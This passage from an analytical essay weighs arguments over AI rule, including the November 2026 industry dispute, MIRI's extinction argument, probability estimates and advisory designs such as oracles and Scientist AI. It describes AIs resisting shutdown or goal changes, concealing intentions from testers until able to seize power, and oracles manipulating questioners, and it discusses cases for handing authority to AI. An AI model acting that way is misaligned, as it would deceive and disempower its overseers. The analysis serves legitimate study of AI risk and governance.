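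This is a better argument for AI rule than superior intelligence alone, but Brennan's principle would count against human government only if that government fell below some minimum standard. Governing worse than an AI would not be enough, just as a competent surgeon remains competent when a better one moves to town. Human government could fall below the standard if, for instance, new weapons required decisions faster than any cabinet could make them. The principle would then favour leaving those decisions to an AI, while humans kept authority over schools and taxes.

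### Decisions that people cannot follow or contest

John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, modelled *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) on Estlund's argument. He uses "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to gather evidence and to make or shape public decisions. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in making them and can understand them.
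2. Algorithms often reach good decisions by methods that people cannot follow.
3. Relying on these algorithms therefore makes public decisions less legitimate, even when the results are good.

Danaher distinguishes this opacity from secrecy. An agency that hides what data it collects can publish the information, but publishing an algorithm does not help if nobody can understand it.

Suppose an AI ruler closes a town's maternity ward because it predicts that the money will save more lives elsewhere. The prediction depends on millions of small correlations, so residents cannot follow the reasoning well enough to find a mistake in it. Even if the AI is right, they can only obey or protest. If a health minister closed the ward for reasons they could follow, they could point out any mistakes.

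If an AI ruler's reasoning were beyond every human, no human could check it. Other AIs might, but people would then have to trust those AIs in the same way. A defender of AI rule can reply that most people cannot follow a central bank's economic models either, and few of them think this makes interest rates illegitimate. But other economists can check the bank's work, and newspapers and opposition parties can publicise what they find.

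Danaher considers two responses to the threat and doubts that either would succeed. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate the technology, for example by having humans review its decisions or enhancing human minds until they could understand them. He wrote before language models could discuss a decision in ordinary language. An AI ruler could answer residents' questions for as long as they liked. This would make its decisions easier to contest if it gave its real reasons and a good objection could change the result. Residents would still lack authority if the AI alone decided which objections were good. If an independent human court decided instead, they would have a real right of appeal, but that would be shared governance rather than AI rule.

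### Human primacy as an inheritance

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, defended human rule in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He thinks people in the industry share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they all think it would be good.

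Ball adapted the lecture into an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. He grants that alignment might succeed and that kind machines might run companies and governments better than people could. Humans would then be like passengers in a very nice car, with no control over where it was going. Ball bases his case for human primacy on the fact that humans built civilisation, including its morality, law and art, and he regards people alive today as the stewards of that inheritance. He does not base it on superior intellect. Many defenders of human control say that AI is a mere tool without genuine understanding, but he thinks this defence will fail as machines solve problems that have defeated people for decades.

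Ball accepts that machines trained on almost the whole written record are also heirs in some sense. According to the Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he answers that AIs may join the conversation of civilisation but must recognise it as a human one. The article objects that he gives virtue and value no role, and so cannot explain what makes human primacy worth defending. The objection is fair. Heirs to a family firm often hire a professional manager without betraying its founders, but if they also hand over their shares, they can no longer dismiss the manager. A handover to AI would be a transfer of that kind. The comparison shows how much people would give up, but it does not show that they are obliged to keep control because humans founded their civilisation.

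Ball's better argument is that he keeps his standing as a citizen even if his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. This is close to Estlund's reason for rejecting rule by experts. Because the argument does not depend on history, it also covers people whose ancestors had little part in building the civilisation that now governs them.

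The usual reply is that most people already control very little. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election was about 1 in 60 million. Billions of people live under governments that no election can remove. If an AI gave them better health and more choice in their private lives, it is hard to see what control they would lose.

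Ball agrees that nobody controls the world from the top, but says that humans collectively still have primacy, because no other species seriously competes with them for resources. Collective primacy is useful even to people with no vote, because human dictators die, their soldiers sometimes desert, and a movement can grow until it brings a government down. A permanent AI ruler would end those possibilities. The reply that many people would lose little under AI rule is therefore weak for citizens of a working democracy and much stronger for people in a lasting dictatorship, who already have a cruel ruler. This reply still defends AI rule, but accepts that it would take something away from people.

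### Consent and self-determination

Teslo writes that a handover would make people the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would consent to it. She also told the New York Times that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because reducing human agency has become a stated goal of technology for the first time.

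The columnist Ezra Klein tests how much people value self-determination in a New York Times essay, which the site Taralej published in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* ("Artificial intelligence can make us richer than ever"). He imagines offering Americans a red button that would make China the supreme world power, advancing so fast that Americans could barely understand what was happening in science or geopolitics. In return, Americans would become richer than ever and get new medicines, cheap energy and long lives in which they might never have to work, but they could never take control back. Klein says AI's visionaries imagine a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

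Readers who refuse to press the button may value self-determination above wealth, but they may also distrust the Chinese government or dislike losing to a rival. The last two motives would not apply to an AI that everyone knew to be benevolent, so a refusal in Klein's case is only weak evidence about how readers would judge rule by such an AI.

A defender of AI rule could answer Teslo by proposing a vote. Suppose every adult on Earth votes and 80% choose AI rule. That is more consent than most governments in history have had, but the other 20% have not consented. An ordinary election also binds the losing side, but they get another chance at the next one. The vote would also bind people who are not yet born. Constitutions do this too, although later generations can amend them.

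If the vote allowed people to withdraw their consent later, they could dismiss the AI and would keep final authority. Ulysses similarly kept his freedom when he ordered his sailors to tie him up, because the order expired once the ship had passed the Sirens. Permanent consent would preserve AI rule, but it would resemble a contract to become a slave. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to make such a contract, because a person who sells himself gives up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. People who reject Mill's view can hold that consent makes permanent AI rule legitimate, though only over those who gave it.

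### Lives without authorship

Zhou records his own refusal in the words "I do not consent". He fears that men who seek power will hand a machine "the pen that writes the story of our species". If they do, he hopes the machine will remember objections like his and give the pen back.

Zhou's argument starts with individuals. He thinks nobody has the single, coherent will that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition requires an AI to identify and carry out. He sees every person, group or AI as a coalition of wills that struggle for control, often productively. A ruler that ended that struggle for good would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject their disempowerment. Zhou concludes that no single force can both have authority over all those wills and deserve trust.

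Every government produces losers, so this argument depends on the losses being permanent. People who lose a democratic vote can try again. People who lose under a benevolent AI would also have some hope if it reopened its decisions whenever people's wishes changed. The only decision it could not reopen while remaining in charge is whether it should rule.

Zhou also worries about what people make for themselves. A friend of his who had never played *Pokémon Blue* competitively asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of the game, and set a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou also sat through a conference talk whose slides all seemed to be in Claude's words. He accepts that language models can make genuine art, but he sees many separate voices turning into one. Klein describes a related exchange on *The Daily Show*. Jacob Coxon, who had come to warn that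 AI could destroy humanity, said he also believed in the promised utopia, in which nobody has a job and everyone has a high income. The host, Jon Stewart, asked whether everyone would just be acting in a play.

A defender of AI rule can reply that these effects come from letting AI do people's work, which can happen under any government. Zhou's examples date from 2026, when humans governed. An AI ruler that only prevented wars could leave people to write their own talks, and it might even reserve some kinds of work for them. So the loss of personal authorship counts against automation more than against AI rule. But this reply doesn't cover collective authorship, which humans lose if the AI decides where civilisation goes, even if they still do their own writing.

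### The company dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a dispute between companies in November 2026. Early in the month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that he wanted people to have agency over the future and that advocating for this was important. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, then commented on a mathematical breakthrough by Anthropic, writing on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

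On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that such remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills does not say how many employees merely expected a handover and how many favoured one. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

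Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei told the New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. In an essay from the same year, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

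Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He called handing over government to AI a terrible idea and said he had mixed views only about automating particular tasks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

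Amodei's full post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, addresses one of his previous remarks, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that he did not address them. He had once said that democracies might someday need fully autonomous weapons, and he replied that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its current models power such weapons. He did not discuss his example of an economy run by AI systems, which fits his distinction badly because deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. However, he had described such an economy as a possibility and had not recommended it.

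Both sides had commercial reasons to speak. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time a week earlier, and Altman, Wang and Ball all worked for its competitors. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered more than slogans in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that they did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits.

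### Amodei's argument from autocracy

In his post, Amodei also argued that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", but only part of it does. People oppose autocrats largely because autocrats steal, surround themselves with flatterers, start wars out of vanity and leave power to unfit sons. A benevolent and competent AI would do none of these things. Amodei's argument avoids this difficulty because it rests on legitimacy and self-determination, which apply equally to AI rule, and not on how well autocrats govern. But it gives people who oppose dictators only because of the harm they do no reason to oppose a harmless AI ruler.

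Garrison Lovely, who wrote Obsolete, uses Amodei's demand for democratic legitimacy against him. Lovely argues that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that project and nobody would. The claim that nobody would is a guess, and societies have adopted most technologies without a vote. But by Amodei's own standard, good results do not excuse a lack of legitimacy. If building superintelligence would leave people unable to govern themselves, their claim to decide whether anyone builds it is as strong as their claim to decide who governs them afterwards.

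## The case that advanced AI would cause human extinction

The arguments for and against AI rule assume that someone could build a benevolent AI ruler. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that nobody is close to knowing how, and that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.

### MIRI's argument

MIRI's *The Problem* gives the argument at length. In outline, it has five premises and a conclusion:

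1. AI will not stop at the human level. Once AIs match the best humans at everything, far more capable ones will probably follow soon.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require persistence.
3. Present training methods do not reliably determine which goals an AI ends up with.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, more control and fewer obstacles, and humans are a possible obstacle.
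5. A superintelligence could defeat humanity.
6. Therefore a superintelligence built with present methods would probably take what humans need to live, and they would die as a by-product.

MIRI argues from hardware and past experience that AI can surpass the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can often enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the evolution of larger human brains. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.

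MIRI also claims that AIs vastly outperform people at a task as soon as they can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. This is an exaggeration, because chess programs played for decades before one beat a world champion. In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the argument conceded the point to a critic and suggested a weaker claim, that people can rarely compete for more than a handful of years once AIs rival professionals. The weaker claim still leads to superintelligence, but the delay could matter because AIs of roughly human ability could help with safety research during those years. The critic thought a three-year delay would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

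MIRI illustrates persistence with Stockfish, the leading chess program, which has no desires or emotions but plays to win and changes its plan as soon as a move blocks it. MIRI argues that an AI that could manage an engineering project for years would need similar persistence, and would then have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would make the goal harder to reach. However, persistence at a task need not include resistance to being stopped. A building contractor may work stubbornly for years and still stop when the client cancels the project. MIRI claims only that resistance is the default, and that developers would have to find a reliable way to remove it.

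The premise about training is the most disputed. Developers write a learning procedure, which adjusts a huge network of numbers that nobody fully understands. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested in an interview with Persuasion that people think of the result as a strange alien organism rather than a traditional computer program. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. That taste helped them survive before people invented junk food. Training may similarly give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes only under training conditions.

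Testing might not reveal whether an AI intends to seize power, because an AI with that intention would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Some current models have already deceived their testers. The LessWrong discussion compares the problem to raising a dragon in a city. The owner can study the dragon while it is small, but has to predict correctly how it will behave once it is strong enough to burn the city down.

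The critic replied that a change of conditions does not by itself make failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so MIRI has to explain which changes would be dangerous. The defender asked readers to imagine two dozen changes between a weak AI and one that could take over. If researchers observed half of them early and foresaw half of the rest, six would still surprise them. This shows that surprises are likely, but not that any of the six would be fatal. The best candidate for a fatal change is an AI that is already hiding its intentions, a possibility both sides take seriously. The premise is therefore strongest if AIs learn to conceal their aims before researchers learn to detect this.

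MIRI's minimum estimate of a superintelligence's abilities is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, doing about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but still expects them to win a conflict as easily as a modern army would defeat a medieval one. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but criticizes the book for leaving other assumptions undefended.

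A superintelligence could kill humans without hating them. It might take the land, water and sunlight they depend on, or kill them because they could build a rival superintelligence. Its factories might also give off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months.

MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively in the near future. Such confidence is hard to justify when the argument depends on five premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To reach 90%, each premise would need a probability of about 98%. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), similarly accuses people who fear AI of adding one dubious assumption to another.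 But a 33% chance of everyone's death would still be an extraordinary risk, so this objection is a much stronger reason to doubt MIRI's estimate than to dismiss its concern.

### Why a benevolent ruler is a small target

The laboratory employee expected either a benevolent AI ruler or extinction, and MIRI thinks extinction is far more likely. An AI could have countless goals, and in MIRI's view, few of them would lead to a world in which humans could live. MIRI compares treating the two outcomes as equally likely to saying that a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning because it will either win or lose.

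To rule benevolently, an AI would have to care about people, understand what is good for them, give their welfare enough weight and keep doing all this as its abilities grew. An AI that cared only about making people feel pleasure, for instance, might keep them permanently drugged. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls alignment lethally difficult because he thinks developers cannot yet meet even a standard much lower than an exact match with human values.

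Counting possible goals proves little by itself, because developers do not choose among them at random. Most ways of putting metal parts together do not produce an aircraft, yet engineers build aircraft. MIRI can answer that engineers understand flight and can inspect each part, while AI developers mostly reward good behaviour without knowing what produces it. The lottery comparison therefore depends on whether training can shape goals reliably. If it can, the desired goals may be easy to produce even if they are a small share of the possible ones. The blogger Bayesian Investor agrees with MIRI that AI will surpass humans and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. His biggest disagreement with MIRI is about how hard it is to align an AI well enough.

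An AI could also end up with goals its developers did not intend without killing everyone. If it cared slightly about humans, it might leave them a small share of the Earth's resources while ignoring their wishes about everything else. This would resemble Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario. MIRI's argument supports loss of control more strongly than extinction, because extinction also requires the AI to place almost no value on human survival.

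If MIRI is right, trying to build a benevolent AI ruler now would cause human extinction rather than prevent it.

### Extinction without a singularity

AI might also contribute to human extinction without becoming superintelligent or disobeying anyone. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power advanced AI confers and the easier access it gives to dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the risk because they find a rebellious AI implausible. His point also applies to weaker systems. A perfectly obedient AI would help a murderous group that controlled it, so making AIs obey does not remove this risk.

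The usual example of how AI could cause extinction is an engineered disease. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), AI could sharply lower the barrier to designing biological weapons. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher write that biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

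Killing every human would still be far harder than causing a terrible pandemic. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that studies national security, described in Scientific American a project on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Any such scenario has to explain how these obstacles would be overcome. A disease, for example, would have to reach isolated islands and research stations as well as cities, and leave too few survivors to rebuild a population. Few terrorists want to cause extinction, but easier access to the technology would mean that fewer willing people were needed to attempt it.

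War between states racing to develop AI is another route to extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first state to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power. On this view, AI that automates AI research would turn a small lead into an insurmountable one, and the leader could then easily disable its rivals' defences.

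Suppose two nuclear powers believe this and one is a few months ahead. The other expects to lose its ability to deter an attack, so it has a reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres while it still can. The leader can predict this and has a reason to strike first. Fear of a decisive advantage is enough to start the conflict, even if neither side wants a war and the belief is false. Some people who accept the doctrine hope that the leader would offer its rivals a deal instead.

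Even a large nuclear war might leave survivors in remote places, so war and engineered disease seem more likely to destroy civilisation than to kill everyone. A superintelligence that needed the whole planet could kill the survivors too.

### Probability estimates

People in the field often call their estimate of the risk of extinction "p(doom)". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10%. According to Prospect, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called this estimate "not unreasonable".

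*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects older estimates. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed Scott Alexander's June 2026 estimate in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes Grace and colleagues' survey of thousands of AI researchers.

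| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Extinction | Unless governments respond aggressively soon | MIRI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (2023) | 70% | "AI doom" | None reported | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI (2024) | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | Undefined period, with AIs more capable than humans | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
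| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | Axios |
| Scott Alexander (2026) | 20% | Extinction | None reported | IT之家 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | None reported | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | Over 10% | Extinction | Within ten years | Tom's Hardware |
| AI researchers in the survey | Median 5–10%, average 15–20% | Extinction or something similarly bad | Varies with the wording | Noahpinion |

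These figures measure different things. Some people use "doom" only for literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Amodei's 25% could include futures in which humanity survives under a permanent dictatorship, so his figure may be higher than Hinton's even if they agree on the probability of extinction.

The estimates also cover different periods. MIRI quotes another estimate by Hinton, a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would become 19% over twenty, about twice Hinton's estimate. In 2024, Hinton also said that the risk "of the existential threat" was more than 50%. He may have changed his mind or meant something broader than extinction.

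The conditions attached to an estimate can create an even larger difference. Suppose a person thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, but that there is only a 20% chance that anyone will build one that way. Their overall probability of extinction by this route is 18%. They could honestly say 90% or 18%, and could agree with both MIRI and Alexander.

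Axios also points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. There is no record of other civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at 5% to 50%, but said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Prospect objects that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on its dangers and ignore outside critics. Teslo's caution about predictions from people close to a technology applies here too, so the estimates are poor evidence of the size of the risk, though they are better evidence that concern about extinction is common among people who know the technology well.

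### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker, who teaches at Harvard, published an open letter to Alexander in the magazine Quillette in September 2026. He argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals to humans to AI to omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it needs knowledge of the world that it can gain only by observation and experiment.

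This challenges MIRI's argument at two points. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, an AI could be superhuman at mathematics but incompetent at politics, and it might never gain every skill it needed to defeat humanity. And if knowledge comes from experiments, an AI that thinks fast would still need slow, visible laboratory work to produce a new weapon. An essay in Persuasion goes further, arguing that intelligence, like beauty, cannot be measured objectively.

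Alexander replied with his own open letter, arguing that a vague word can still describe a clear difference. People may disagree about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but everyone agrees that a cruise ship is bigger than both. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. Current AIs are better than humans at some things and worse at others, but Alexander expects that if they keep improving, they will surpass humans even at the skills where AIs are weakest.

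Alexander's reply largely succeeds against the claim that intelligence is too varied to compare. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. The reply is weaker as evidence of what an AI could do in a conflict, because test scores may not predict skill at running factories or deceiving governments. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off and sees no reason to expect this to happen just below the human level, but that doesn't show how far AI will surpass humans.

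Pinker is right that a superintelligence would need to run experiments, but this would slow it down, not necessarily stop it. An AI that seemed helpful might run them openly, with human help and approval. MIRI's argument requires only that the AI become much better than humans at the skills that decide a conflict, not that it be omniscient.

Pinker also thinks that people who tell doomsday stories confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two are clearly different in humans, since many brilliant people have no wish to rule. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, and an AI might take control of power stations because it needs electricity. Pinker's objection is stronger against the assumption that an AI would pursue one goal whatever the consequences. An AI with many moderate goals might leave people room to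 live, if human survival was one of those goals or barely interfered with the others.

### Whether AI would protect humans or need them

The essay in Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. AI could help deflect an asteroid, limit climate change or prevent the collapse of food supplies. People could misuse it to design a virus, but the same AI might help scientists develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even one that worked against all such threats. A ban on AI could therefore deprive humanity of tools it needs to survive. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the AI expert Jerry Kaplan likewise compares extinction by AI to an alien invasion, which is possible but too unlikely to worry about, and says that biological and nuclear war are real dangers.

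The best reply is that these benefits and dangers may come from different kinds of AI. A specialised system that designs vaccines need not be a superintelligence, and MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research would allow such systems even during a long halt. The vaccine example also assumes that defence can keep up with attack, which Barnett and Scher doubt. The objection is strongest if other threats to human survival are large and only a general superintelligence could remove them. Even then, the superintelligence would have to be aligned, and the dispute is about whether it would be.

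Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and philosopher, gives a different reason for confidence. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, he argues that humans already work hard for AI. They mine rare metals, make chips, build power stations and compete to improve the machines, while requiring little from the AI. He also thinks an AI would prefer space, because machines work best in a cold vacuum and the resources there are practically boundless. In his view, it would have little reason to fight humans for a wet planet whose main attractions are the humans themselves and the materials they extract.

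MIRI uses the example of horses to answer the argument that an AI would keep humans alive because they are useful. People kept huge numbers of horses for work until motor vehicles did the work more cheaply, and then slaughtered many of them. Economists have shown that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI points out that the stronger party may gain more by taking what the weaker one has. Humans would be safe only while they remained the most efficient way for the AI to get something it needed.

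Stock's own story supports this reply. He imagines an AI that wants to remove humanity and waits a hundred years while people hand over their transport, factories, food and homes to machines. The AI then switches itself off and the world goes dark. Stock tells the story to show how unlikely this ending is, but by the time the AI switches itself off, robots can do everything people do, so human labour has lost its value. People's usefulness would therefore only delay the danger.

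The point about space is stronger, since it does not depend on human labour. If the resources beyond the Earth are vast, an AI would give up very little by leaving the Earth to humans, and even slight concern for them might be enough for it to do so. But an AI would begin on the Earth, where the nearest materials and factories are, and people who could build a rival would remain a threat to it. Stock's argument suggests that an AI would have less motive to cause extinction, but human survival would still depend on whether the AI cared about humans at all.

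### The off switch and the halt

MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Barnett and Scher compare four courses that governments could take and rate the risks of each:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
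| US national project: the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: governments leave most decisions to companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: states deter one another from building advanced AI by threatening to sabotage it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements that depend heavily on MIRI's view of alignment. On that view, a national project has a high risk of loss of control because it would race to build a machine that nobody knows how to steer. MIRI expects that even if the United States won the race, power would soon pass from the government to the machine. Someone who thinks alignment is easier could rate that risk much lower, but would still have to consider how rival states might react.

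In April 2026, MIRI believed the world was on the light-touch course, under which companies would continue to race and the public release of powerful models would make misuse easier. Threats of sabotage might slow the race even if states had little trust in each other. However, each state would need to see what its rivals were building, and a mistaken threat or an actual attack could lead to war.

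The off switch is the set of technical, legal and institutional systems that would let humanity stop dangerous AI projects. It would include a register of the advanced chips that AI needs, a limited number of monitored sites for the most advanced work, and an agreed chain of command for a shutdown. The halt is the decision to use the off switch. It might begin as a short pause after an accident and become a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI that lasts until researchers understand how to build it safely.

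A halt would have considerable drawbacks. People would wait longer for the benefits of AI, and some would die of illnesses that a general AI might have found treatments for in time. MIRI's exemption for specialised AI would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. The halt might also last for decades, and Barnett and Scher concede that it isn't a complete strategy, because humanity would eventually have to decide when and how to resume.

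A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Rival states would have to agree on what to ban, allow inspections and punish violations. They would also have to restrict the publication of discoveries that make superintelligence cheaper to build, which would limit scientific freedom. Controlling chips is promising now because few companies can make the most advanced ones, but it would become harder if production spread.

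An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could abuse its power, which is why the risk of a lasting bad regime is rated medium. Like Goertzel's AI Nanny, the authority would suppress dangerous technology everywhere, but humans would run it. MIRI considers the risk of abuse fairly low if many countries create the system together before any of them has a decisive lead.

Bayesian Investor calls a halt "both expensive and risky" and puts most of his hopes in plans that do not need one. A failed halt could be worse than a gradual slowdown, because if states kept making chips for other purposes and the agreement collapsed, they could use all of them at once in a sudden race.

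The off switch alone would cost less and might attract wider support. States could build it before agreeing on a halt and use it to contain smaller accidents, such as AI systems flooding the internet with traffic. Some politicians already want to go further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it, according to Noahpinion. A national ban would stop only the projects within one country's reach, and MIRI says that even joint action by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough.

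## Proposals in which AI advises and humans decide

Some people want the knowledge an advanced AI could supply without making it a ruler or banning it. They propose keeping it in an advisory role by withholding something from it. An oracle has no means of acting, Scientist AI has no goals, an artificial moral adviser has no values of its own, and an AI mediator has no vote.

### Oracles

An oracle is a superintelligence that only answers questions. Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, and he examined the design with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). A doctor might ask an oracle which molecule would stop a virus, but people would have to make and test the molecule because the oracle would have no robots, money or internet connection.

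An oracle can still affect the world because people read its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider whether it could manipulate its questioners, and which questions are safe to ask. Asking for a proof of a theorem is fairly safe because mathematicians can check each line, but a plan to end poverty could contain a harmful step that nobody recognises. They also discuss utility indifference, a control that adjusts the oracle's goals so that it does equally well whether or not a certain event, such as its own shutdown, happens. The oracle then has no reason to influence that event. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

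The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* includes an argument that an oracle must have goals because it has to select the few correct beliefs from many possible ones. But selection alone doesn't give an oracle a reason to change the world. A satnav selects one route from millions and does nothing to clear the roads. An oracle is more likely to try to influence events if training rewards it for predictions that come true, because it could then earn reward by making them come true. For example, if it forecast a bank's collapse, customers might withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

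### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues want to remove the AI's goals as well. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the evidence, and the other would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

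Suppose a laboratory asks whether a new drug is dangerous. The theory that fits the evidence best has a 90% chance of being right and implies a 1% risk of serious harm. A rival theory has a 10% chance of being right and implies a 60% risk. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. A system that relied only on the best theory would report 1%.

To stop goals from emerging, Bengio and his colleagues would train the system on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world. They might also ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever read the forecast. The system could not improve its score on that question by starting a panic with its forecast.

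They foresee three uses: speeding up human science, checking whether another AI's planned actions would cause harm, and helping researchers build smarter AIs more safely. The checking could go beyond advice. If the system automatically blocked every action with more than a 5% risk of harm, people would choose the threshold but not decide each case.

Users could also use Scientist AI to pursue their own goals. A politician could repeatedly ask which action would most probably bring him to power, and feed the answers to software that carried out the actions. The combined system would act as an agent even though Scientist AI itself had no goals. The proposal therefore reduces the risk that an AI rebels much more than the risk that people misuse it.

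### Artificial moral advisers

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a personal adviser in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They started from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, is impartial and consistent, and feels no passions that could distort judgement. Their adviser would have similar advantages over a human but take its moral principles from the user.

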